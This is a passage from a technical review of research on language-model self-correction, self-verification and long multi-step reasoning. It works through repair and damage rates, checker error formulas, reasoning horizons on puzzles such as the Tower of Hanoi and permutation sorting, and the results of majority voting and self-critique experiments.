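Yang and colleagues first consider a single question. Because each prompt contains only the latest answer, they treat the chances of repair and damage as the same in every round. This also requires every wrong answer to that question to be equally easy to repair. For a whole dataset, they assume that the average chances stay constant. Questions differ, however, so the average repair rate may fall as revision fixes the easy cases and leaves harder ones. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, they found the averages nearly constant over several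 rounds.

They then estimated the rates from one round and compared the predicted curve with the results of five actual rounds. The two matched closely in the combinations they tried from eight models and eight datasets. They also artificially set the initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and Llama ended at about the same accuracy each time. This supports the formula's implication that the starting accuracy doesn't affect where the loop ends. However, the prompts mostly just repeated the question, and the models sampled their answers randomly. Both conditions keep the rates steadier than they would be in a loop that accumulates critiques or always picks the most probable token.

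Yang and colleagues call *r*/(*r* + *d*) an upper bound, which is misleading for a loop that starts above it. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards the limit from above. The new prompt changed the rates, and therefore the level at which the loop settled.

*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same formula and applies it to reasoning models. For a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, predicted and actual final accuracy differed by an average of 2.88 percentage points across five mathematics benchmarks. But the paper defines the limit using rates observed while the loop runs on the dataset. If those rates and the final accuracy come from the same long run, close agreement is nearly automatic. For each question, changes from right to wrong alternate with changes back, so the two totals are nearly equal and *r*/(*r*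 + *d*) is close to the run's average accuracy. Predicting final accuracy from the rates in one round is a much stricter test.

Repair and damage rates also depend on the mix of problems. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions to arithmetic problems at five depths, and used the measured rates to predict accuracy on a new sample. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the new sample had the same mix of depths, but 7.1 points when it had only one depth. Using separate rates for each depth reduced the latter error only to 3.8 points. Rates measured on a mixed benchmark may therefore be poor predictors of accuracy on a batch of unusually hard problems.

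### A loop that stops when a checker accepts

Many loops return the first answer that a checker accepts instead of running for a fixed number of rounds. These loops need a different calculation because an accepted answer, right or wrong, is not revised further.

Take the Game of 24 results from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, who had GPT-4 both propose and check answers. Its first guess was right on 5% of puzzles. In separate tests of its checking, it rejected 20.7% of right answers and accepted 10.4% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 guesses, 50 would be right and 950 wrong. The checker would accept about 40 of the right ones and 99 of the wrong ones, so about 29% of the accepted answers would be right. With *f* for the false rejection rate and *g* for the false acceptance rate, the general formula is

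$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)g}$$

If *g* is zero, as with a sound verifier, every accepted answer is right, and false rejections only add attempts. If *g* is not zero, more attempts can't raise the share above this value, because each new guess also gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. A checker helps only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of right colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong.

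| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| First guess right, *p* | 5% | 16% |
| False rejection rate, *f* | 20.7% | 95.8% |
| False acceptance rate, *g* | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Predicted share right among accepted answers | 29% | 11% |
| Predicted score with a limit of 15 rounds | 26% | 13% |
| Observed score | 3% | 2% |

Stechly and colleagues stopped each run after 15 rounds and scored the latest answer if the checker had accepted none. The fifth row accounts for this cutoff, which makes little difference. The formula correctly predicts that self-checking lowers accuracy on graph colouring, but not by how much. On the Game of 24 it predicts a large gain where the experiment found none.

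### Unequal difficulty

The predictions assume that every problem is equally hard, so each guess at any Game of 24 puzzle has a 5% chance of being right. Resampling with a sound verifier tests this assumption directly, because it involves no critique and no checking errors. If every guess has probability *p* of being right, *N* guesses include at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

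| Guesses per problem | Game of 24, predicted | Game of 24, observed | Graph colouring, predicted | Graph colouring, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 54% | 28% | 93% | 40% |
| 25 | 72% | 42% | 99% | 44% |
| 150 | over 99% | 70% | not tested | not tested |

On graph colouring, ten more guesses solved only four more problems out of 100, so GPT-4 evidently coloured some graphs easily and others almost never. No single accuracy per guess fits all the Game of 24 results either. An accuracy of 2.2% would fit both 28% and 42%, and the first-guess score of five out of 100 is imprecise enough to allow it, but it would also imply 96% after 150 guesses, well above the 70% observed.

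Unequal difficulty matters because extra attempts help only on problems the model can solve. In the extreme case, GPT-4 would always solve five puzzles out of 100 and never solve the other 95. Checking and retrying could then produce at most five right answers, close to the three in the experiment. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) avoids the error of treating all tasks as equally difficult by giving each task its own success probability and checking error rates, and averaging only at the end.

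The same correction moves the graph-colouring prediction further from the observed 2%. If GPT-4 always solved 16 of the graphs and never solved the others, the loop would score 16%, because every accepted colouring of those 16 would be right. Less extreme differences in difficulty would give a score between 11% and 16%, so the observed 2% must have another cause.

### Guesses that depend on earlier guesses

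The formula also assumes that each guess is independent of the earlier ones and just as likely to be right. In the experiment, every new prompt contained all the previous attempts and GPT-4's critiques of them. The checker rejected nearly every correct colouring, so a correct first answer was usually marked wrong in the next prompt. Stechly and colleagues say the loop rejected most answers and then ran out of time on later, worse ones. The fall from 16% to 2% fits that account, since later answers would have been as good as the first if the guesses had been independent.

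Models can also get stuck. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied repeated program repair and found that, among runs that never recovered, 38% produced the same wrong program for ten attempts when the prompt contained only the critique, and 49% did when it contained the full history. Each of these runs effectively made only one guess. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since a failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed.

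A checker's error rates can also change with the source of the answers. Stechly and colleagues measured most of theirs on constructed answers, such as a correct expression with one number altered. When GPT-4 checked 100 of its own Game of 24 answers, it judged 71 correctly, compared with 87% overall. The published error counts imply that at least 25 of the 29 mistakes were wrong answers that it accepted, so its false acceptance rate on its own work was at least 25%. A model may be more likely to accept the kinds of wrong answers it tends to produce. Using 25% instead of 10.4% in the formula lowers the prediction from 29% to 14%.

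In a variant of the experiment, GPT-4 reasoned step by step before each verdict. The results show when the simple calculation is still useful. On the Game of 24, GPT-4's false acceptance rate fell to 0.2%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that, with *N* independent samples, wrong acceptances lower the success rate by at most *N* times this rate, or about three percentage points for 15 guesses. The loop scored 32%, not far below the 38% it reached when a program checked the guesses. On graph colouring, step-by-step checking lowered the false rejection rate to 60% and raised the false acceptance rate to 11%. From these rates, the formula predicts that 41% of accepted colourings would be right, but the loop solved none of the 100 problems.

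## Experiments that make the problem longer

To separate occasional slips from a missing procedure, researchers keep a puzzle's rules fixed and increase the number of steps. They can then compare the scores with the formula for independent errors.

### Worked examples on Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used an especially easy version, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The player only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The worked examples in the prompt showed small stacks, and the test problems had 3 to 20 blocks.

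The prompts ranged from general advice to a method for exactly this kind of problem:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that explain why each move is legal | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for all Blocksworld problems | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of a method for single stacks only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

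Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps only when the examples closely resemble the problem. The scores support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests, since the general method (put every block on the table, then rebuild) did almost as well with GPT-4 and better with Claude. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply once the stacks grew beyond the sizes in the examples, even though the procedure for 20 blocks is the same as for three.

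Results were better on one other task, in which the prompt described a coin that starts heads up and listed who flipped it and who did not. This is the parity problem in words. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes with up to four steps, and its accuracy first dropped below 90% at 31 steps.

The same researchers also tried to rule out accumulated errors as the cause of failure. They built long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit, so only 118 different operations can occur. Every model they tested got all 118 right, yet GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. The researchers infer that the model had not learned the algorithm. However, perfect scores on isolated operations don't show that a model performs them without error inside a long solution. It may calculate 3 + 4 correctly in isolation but slip when it has to find that operation in a long expression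 and copy out the rest.

### Apple's four puzzles

Those models had no special training in long reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, ran similar experiments on reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge at will:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
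- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the same game as Blocksworld, here with a fixed pattern of starting and final stacks.

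A simulator checked every move. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models pulled ahead at medium sizes, but beyond some size both kinds scored close to zero. For DeepSeek-R1, this happened at very different solution lengths:

| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size *N* | Size at which R1 scored near zero |
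|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^*N* − 1 | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (*N* + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to *N* | 30 blocks |

On the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move would produce something very similar to what Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse of reasoning, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, in 18.2% of attempts. If errors are independent, that implies a mistake in about 0.67% of moves. At the same error rate, R1 would solve the puzzle in 43% of attempts with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. With 25 attempts, a 3% success rate would usually produce one success or none.

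A constant error rate per move cannot explain all the failures, though. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so a model that follows it makes the same early moves in both cases. Something about the larger puzzle made Claude less reliable from the start. The River Crossing failures are even harder to attribute to accumulated errors, because the solution has only 11 moves and the first illegal move came as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

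The models' reasoning also grew longer with the size of the puzzle up to about the point of collapse, then became shorter, mostly with plenty of the token allowance left. This pattern was clearest for o3-mini.

In another test, adding a solution algorithm to the prompt did not improve accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence that the models cannot reliably carry out prescribed steps. However, the Checker Jumping algorithm is a backtracking search, so the model still has to try moves until a sequence works, which is nearly all the work. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but it is a textbook procedure that the models had probably already learned in training.

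### Output limits and unsolvable instances

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply published soon after the paper, attributed the apparent collapse mostly to the design of the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the reply.

The clearest error was in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues originally marked models wrong for failing to solve these cases, but have since restricted the test to fewer than six pairs. Their main finding for this puzzle still holds, because the models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which does have a solution.

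Lawsen also argues that the models hit their token limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. The revised Apple paper drops all sizes above 12. But nine disks need only about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached the limit. He suggests instead that they stopped before they had to, and cites a model that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

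A model that stopped early would produce a correct but incomplete list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. The output limit therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at eight or nine disks.

R1 still failed when it always picked its most probable next token, a setting meant to rule out random slips. On the Tower of Hanoi, it failed one disk earlier. This is weak evidence because each puzzle has only one starting position per size. Without random sampling, R1 gives essentially the same answer every time, so 25 attempts amount to one.

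Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a precise figure. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves in text, which the original experiment measured.

### The permutation task and its five conditions

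*The Deterministic Horizon*, by Guo, Wu and Yiu, goes further than the Apple paper. It claims that the transformer architecture itself limits how many exact steps a model can track. Its main task is to turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. For example, three swaps turn 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5:

1. Swap the first two numbers to get 1, 3, 4, 2, 5.
2. Swap the third and fourth to get 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.
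3. Swap the second and third to get 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. This equals the number of pairs in the wrong order, so repeatedly swapping any neighbours in the wrong order gives a shortest solution. The task therefore needs careful bookkeeping but hardly any search. A checking program applies the model's swaps to the starting arrangement and accepts any sequence that reaches the target, even if it is longer than necessary.

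Guo, Wu and Yiu tested 12 models on 5,000 puzzles with depths from 1 to 60. They compared ordinary chain of thought with four changes to the procedure. The table gives accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps for four of the models.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4% | 28.3% | 34.8% | 42.1% |
| The prompt also gives the length of the shortest solution | 22.1% | 34.2% | 41.3% | 48.3% |
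| The prompt also encourages longer reasoning | 19.0% | 29.1% | 35.6% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuning on shortest solutions | 19.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Access to an exact solver | 78.3% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 94.2% |

Across all 12 models, chain of thought scored 17% to 42%, and the solver scored 76% to 94%. Encouraging the models to reason longer added about one point. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) added 0.9 points.

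The effect of depth is clearest for GPT-4o:

| Depth | Chain of thought | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

In a sample of 2,847 failed solutions from all the tasks in the study, the most common error, at 35%, was putting an item in the wrong place. For instance, after swapping the second and third numbers of 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, a model wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 instead of 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. In another 27%, the model applied an operation incorrectly, and in 21% it declared success too soon.

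### An error rate that grows with depth

To describe the decline, Guo, Wu and Yiu replace the constant error rate with one that rises along the chain. If all earlier steps were right, step *d* goes wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon(d)=\varepsilon_0+\gamma\,\frac{d}{L}$$

Here ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ sets how fast errors increase, and *L* is the number of steps over which the model can make good use of what it has written. *L* is far smaller than the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The data determine only the ratio γ/*L*, so the separate values of γ and *L* are a convention.

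As with a constant error rate, the chances for the single steps multiply, so the error rates add up in the exponent. The sum 1 + 2 + … + *d* is roughly *d*²/2, which gives

$$P(\text{no error in } d \text{ steps})\lesssim\exp\left(-\varepsilon_0 d-\frac{\gamma d^2}{2L}\right)$$

The "deterministic horizon" *d*\* is the depth at which this expression equals one half. Taking logarithms gives a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is

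$$d^*=\frac{-\varepsilon_0L+\sqrt{\varepsilon_0^2L^2+2\gamma L\ln 2}}{\gamma}$$

For GPT-4o, the fitted starting error is 2%, with γ = 0.15 and *L* = 150. The error rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points per step and reaches about 4.2% by step 22. Inserting the numbers gives

$$d^*=\frac{-3+\sqrt{9+31.19}}{0.15}\approx 22.3$$

The horizon is the depth at which a model's accuracy crosses 50%. A constant error rate of 2% per step would put it at about 35 steps, while the measured horizons for the 12 models range from 19 to 31. At the same error rate, a model could take only 2.4 steps before its accuracy fell to 95%.

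The formula predicts at most 35% accuracy at depth 30, and GPT-4o scored 34%. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula because its parameters came from the same accuracy curve. A rising error rate fits that curve much better than a constant one. But the deeper puzzles also had more items, because eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so part of the apparent rise may come from longer lists rather than later steps. Other tasks in the study avoid this problem. In one, models had to follow a finite automaton with at most 16 states, and GPT-4o had a similar horizon of 21 steps. This result supports the rough location of the horizon, but not the exact form of the error curve.

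### Is there an architectural ceiling?

The large gap between chain of thought and the solver is weak evidence for a ceiling. The solver takes the starting arrangement and the target and returns the complete solution, which the model only has to pass on. Even so, models failed on 6% to 24% of the deeper puzzles because of mistakes in formatting, reading or copying. The experiment shows how much a ready-made solver helps, but it doesn't test whether a model could write one. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that the gap is an upper bound on the benefit of delegation.

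The experiments also did not establish the upper limits of the reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort, a setting that controls how much they reason, so the paper describes the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds. The smaller o3-mini had a longer horizon than o3, at 31 steps against 29, which the paper attributes to its reasoning strategy.

The fine-tuning result carries most of the argument, and it comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters, trained three times over on 5,000 examples. The gain of 0.9 points is an average over puzzles deeper than 20 swaps. On shallower ones, fine-tuning helped considerably:

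| Depth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 86.5% | 92.7% | 1.07 |
| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 1.06 |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 1.06 |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | 1.02 |
| Over 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 1.03 |

According to Guo, Wu and Yiu, fine-tuning can lower the starting error ε₀ but not the rate at which errors grow. If so, their formula predicts that lowering ε₀ by *x* multiplies the chance of an error-free run by e^(*xd*). This ratio should increase with depth *d*, but here it shrinks. The training evidently improved something that matters mainly in short solutions. The cause could be a limit of the architecture, too little training, or too few long examples. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers on Sudoku, and some completed chains of over a million tokens, which shows that a transformer can go much further with suitable training and a way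 to summarise its progress.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also indirect. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that attention spreads over more text as the chain grows, which blurs the model's record of the current state. In five open models, wider attention correlated with lower accuracy, at about −0.7. But both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. They estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that their theoretical model requires.

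A further test cut the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and the horizon stayed at 27 or 28 steps. The model's solutions averaged about 1,400 tokens and fit easily into either window, so the smaller window could hardly have affected the result.

The horizon also does not reliably rank models. Llama-3.3-70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 steps against 22) but solves fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (24.6% against 28.3%), so its accuracy must drop much more sharply past the horizon.

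### When a model reads its own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, offers a different explanation for rising error rates. Its task requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

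In one experiment, the user gave one word per turn and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The arithmetic test of Stechly and colleagues could not detect this gap between isolated and later steps.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with ones that were all correct, or with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, any loss of accuracy must come from the length of the text. Very large models had almost no such loss. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. In their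 explanation, a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a plausible continuation.

Several remedies had very different effects:

- Asking the model to check its previous total before each turn gave mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
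- Showing the model only the most recent turns helped substantially. This works here because the latest total contains everything the next step needs.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers per turn brought only a small improvement for Gemma3-12B, much less than spending the same number of tokens on chain of thought.
- Using a reasoning model removed the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong.

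Prompting an ordinary model to write a chain of thought did not have the same effect, so the training seems to matter. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and the conversation did not include their earlier reasoning. Either fact might explain why the errors did no harm.

In a manual review of realistic agent tasks, about 48% of failures in AlfWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions that require web searches and other tools) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

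### How far models got in a single answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add no more than about six. Reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table gives the per-step error rate that would produce 80% accuracy at that length if errors were independent.

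| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These counts date from September 2025, and newer models probably get further, but they already rule out a general limit of 20 or 30 exact steps for transformers that write out their reasoning. They don't contradict the measured horizons on permutations, because adding a number to a total is much easier than keeping 16 items in order. A model can also split the sum into parts and combine the results. To test a task that is harder to split, the researchers had models multiply a series of 2 × 2 matrices. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two, and written reasoning again helped substantially.

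The number of steps is therefore a useful measure only within one task. The same model can reliably perform hundreds of additions and fail on an 11-move river crossing.

### A million moves with voting

A program can also prevent errors from accumulating by dividing the task into very small steps and checking for agreement on each. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used this approach on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, assigns each move to a separate agent and samples answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move, both with this rule and with a simpler one that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

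A short calculation shows why a lead of three votes can be enough. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree. Any series of votes that the wrong answer wins contains three more wrong votes than right ones, so it is (ε/(1 − ε))³ times as likely as the same series with right and wrong exchanged. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability

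$$\frac{\varepsilon^3}{\varepsilon^3+(1-\varepsilon)^3}\approx\varepsilon^3$$

With voting, a model has even odds of completing all 1,048,575 moves if its error rate per answer, ε, is 0.86%. Without voting, the same error rate would give even odds of completing only about 80 moves. If ε rose to 2%, about nine moves would go wrong even with voting, and the chance of a perfect run would be about 0.01%.

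Most moves needed only the minimum number of votes, and the number of undecided moves then fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. A few took notably more rounds, which suggests that some positions were harder and that errors on them were correlated. To limit correlated errors, the system also screens out suspect answers, a step called "red-flagging".

The result seems to conflict with the small benefit of voting in the running-sum experiment. The difference probably lies in how often the most common answer was right. Voting makes the most likely answer almost certain to be chosen, which helps a model that picks the right move 99.9% of the time but hurts one that usually makes the same mistake. Gemma also voted with its own earlier errors in view, which could push all its answers in the same wrong direction.

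MAKER therefore depends on a task that someone can divide into steps a model almost always gets right. The Tower of Hanoi is ideal because a simple rule determines each move from the current position. River Crossing is much less suitable because a legal move may lead to a dead end several moves later. With three votes per move, the method also requires more than 3.1 million model answers, while a recursive program of a few lines can print the same list of moves almost instantly.

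## Experiments on self-critique without outside feedback

A loop's repair and damage rates can only be measured by experiment. The best-known experiments are in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). When 2023 models revised their answers without outside feedback, accuracy never rose on the chosen benchmarks and usually fell. Later work has found clear gains, mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

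### Accuracy with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues used three prompts in sequence: the question, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". In one version, they stopped the loop as soon as an answer matched the answer key, as in Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA tests and other earlier work that had reported large gains. In the other, they used no key, and the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

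| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, with the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
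| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | not tested | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

With the key, every score rose. Without it, every score was lower after two rounds than before.

Besides preventing damage, oracle feedback on multiple-choice questions reveals part of the answer, since each rejection rules out an option. CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, has five options per question. Guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would correct half of the questions the model first got wrong within two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with self-critique, and GPT-4's from 82% to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached.

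Asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. None improved accuracy, but the size of the loss varied. With the best wording, GPT-4 Turbo answered only one fewer of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, which is hardly evidence of harm. Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 62% to 41.5% after two rounds.

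Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

### Equal cost and equally good first prompts

One round of self-correction takes three model calls, which could instead produce three independent answers. Self-consistency samples several answers and takes a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

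| Answers generated | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored higher than a single answer but lower than voting with the same number of answers. Self-critique scored lower than both debate and voting. A slightly later version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after self-critique, which used three calls, the same number as the smallest vote.

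A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. Madaan and colleagues asked a model to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but their first prompt did not clearly say that every concept had to appear. The feedback prompt then asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

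### A reflection experiment that showed the model the answer

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, reported significant gains from reflection for all nine models they tested. They gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and had it reflect only on those it got wrong. The prompt stated that the model's answer was wrong and included the correct answer. A program deleted the letter and text of the answer options from the reflection before the model tried again.

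GPT-4 got 214 questions wrong at first. The table gives its results with different kinds of reflection in the second prompt.

| What the second prompt contained | Final accuracy | Share of the 214 errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that the first answer was wrong | 82.7% | 19% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 25% |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6% | 42% |
| A worked solution | 92.5% | 65% |
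| All reflections, with nothing deleted | 97.1% | 86% |

The first row is the closest to a plain retry, and 19% is about what blind guessing among four or five options would achieve. Advice added only a little. The large gains came from explanations and solutions that the model wrote after being shown the correct answer, and Renze and Guven acknowledge that these texts point indirectly to that answer. Since the models never revised a right answer, the experiment also could not measure how often reflection would turn right answers into wrong ones. It shows that a model can use a good hint but leaves open whether it can produce one unaided.

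### Finding an error and fixing it

To revise successfully, a model has to notice an error and then correct it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as word sorting and multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first wrong step in each. On the four tasks that people annotated, at least three annotators read each chain, and they almost always agreed.

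In one example, the model had to put four words in alphabetical order. It correctly compared "phone" with "ponderosa" but left "hypochlorite" out of the combined list. Spotting this error takes no special knowledge. Even so, the best result came from GPT-4 judging one step at a time, and it gave the right error location in only 52.9% of chains.

Results varied greatly with the task and the prompt. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about each step, it correctly located 90.7% of errors in a task about people swapping objects. In logical deduction, it located only 10.3% this way, compared with 67.7% when it simply answered yes or no for each step. More elaborate checking also produced more false alarms on error-free reasoning chains. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgement is another chance to report an error that isn't there.

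In the test of fixing errors, PaLM 2 received the true location of the wrong step. It kept everything before that step, sampled a different version of the step, and continued from there. The control repeated this procedure from a randomly chosen location.

| Task | Repair rate, true location | Damage rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Damage rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
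| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Knowing the location of the error roughly doubled the repair rate on most tasks and more than tripled it for brackets. Some right answers still became wrong, because a chain can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The rates at which this happened are rough, since four of the tasks had only 45 chains with right answers.

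"Can correct" here means only that the model resampled from the location of the error, without reading a critique or working out what had gone wrong. The new attempt succeeded in 18% to 44% of cases. This is still useful if something can locate the error. In simulations with less accurate locations, gains outweighed losses on most tasks once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right, which is higher than GPT-4's overall accuracy at locating errors. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, even with the true location, the rates of gain and loss on the swapped-objects task would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

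### Do stronger models leave harder errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested detection and repair separately on 500 of the longer GSM8K problems. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Number of wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
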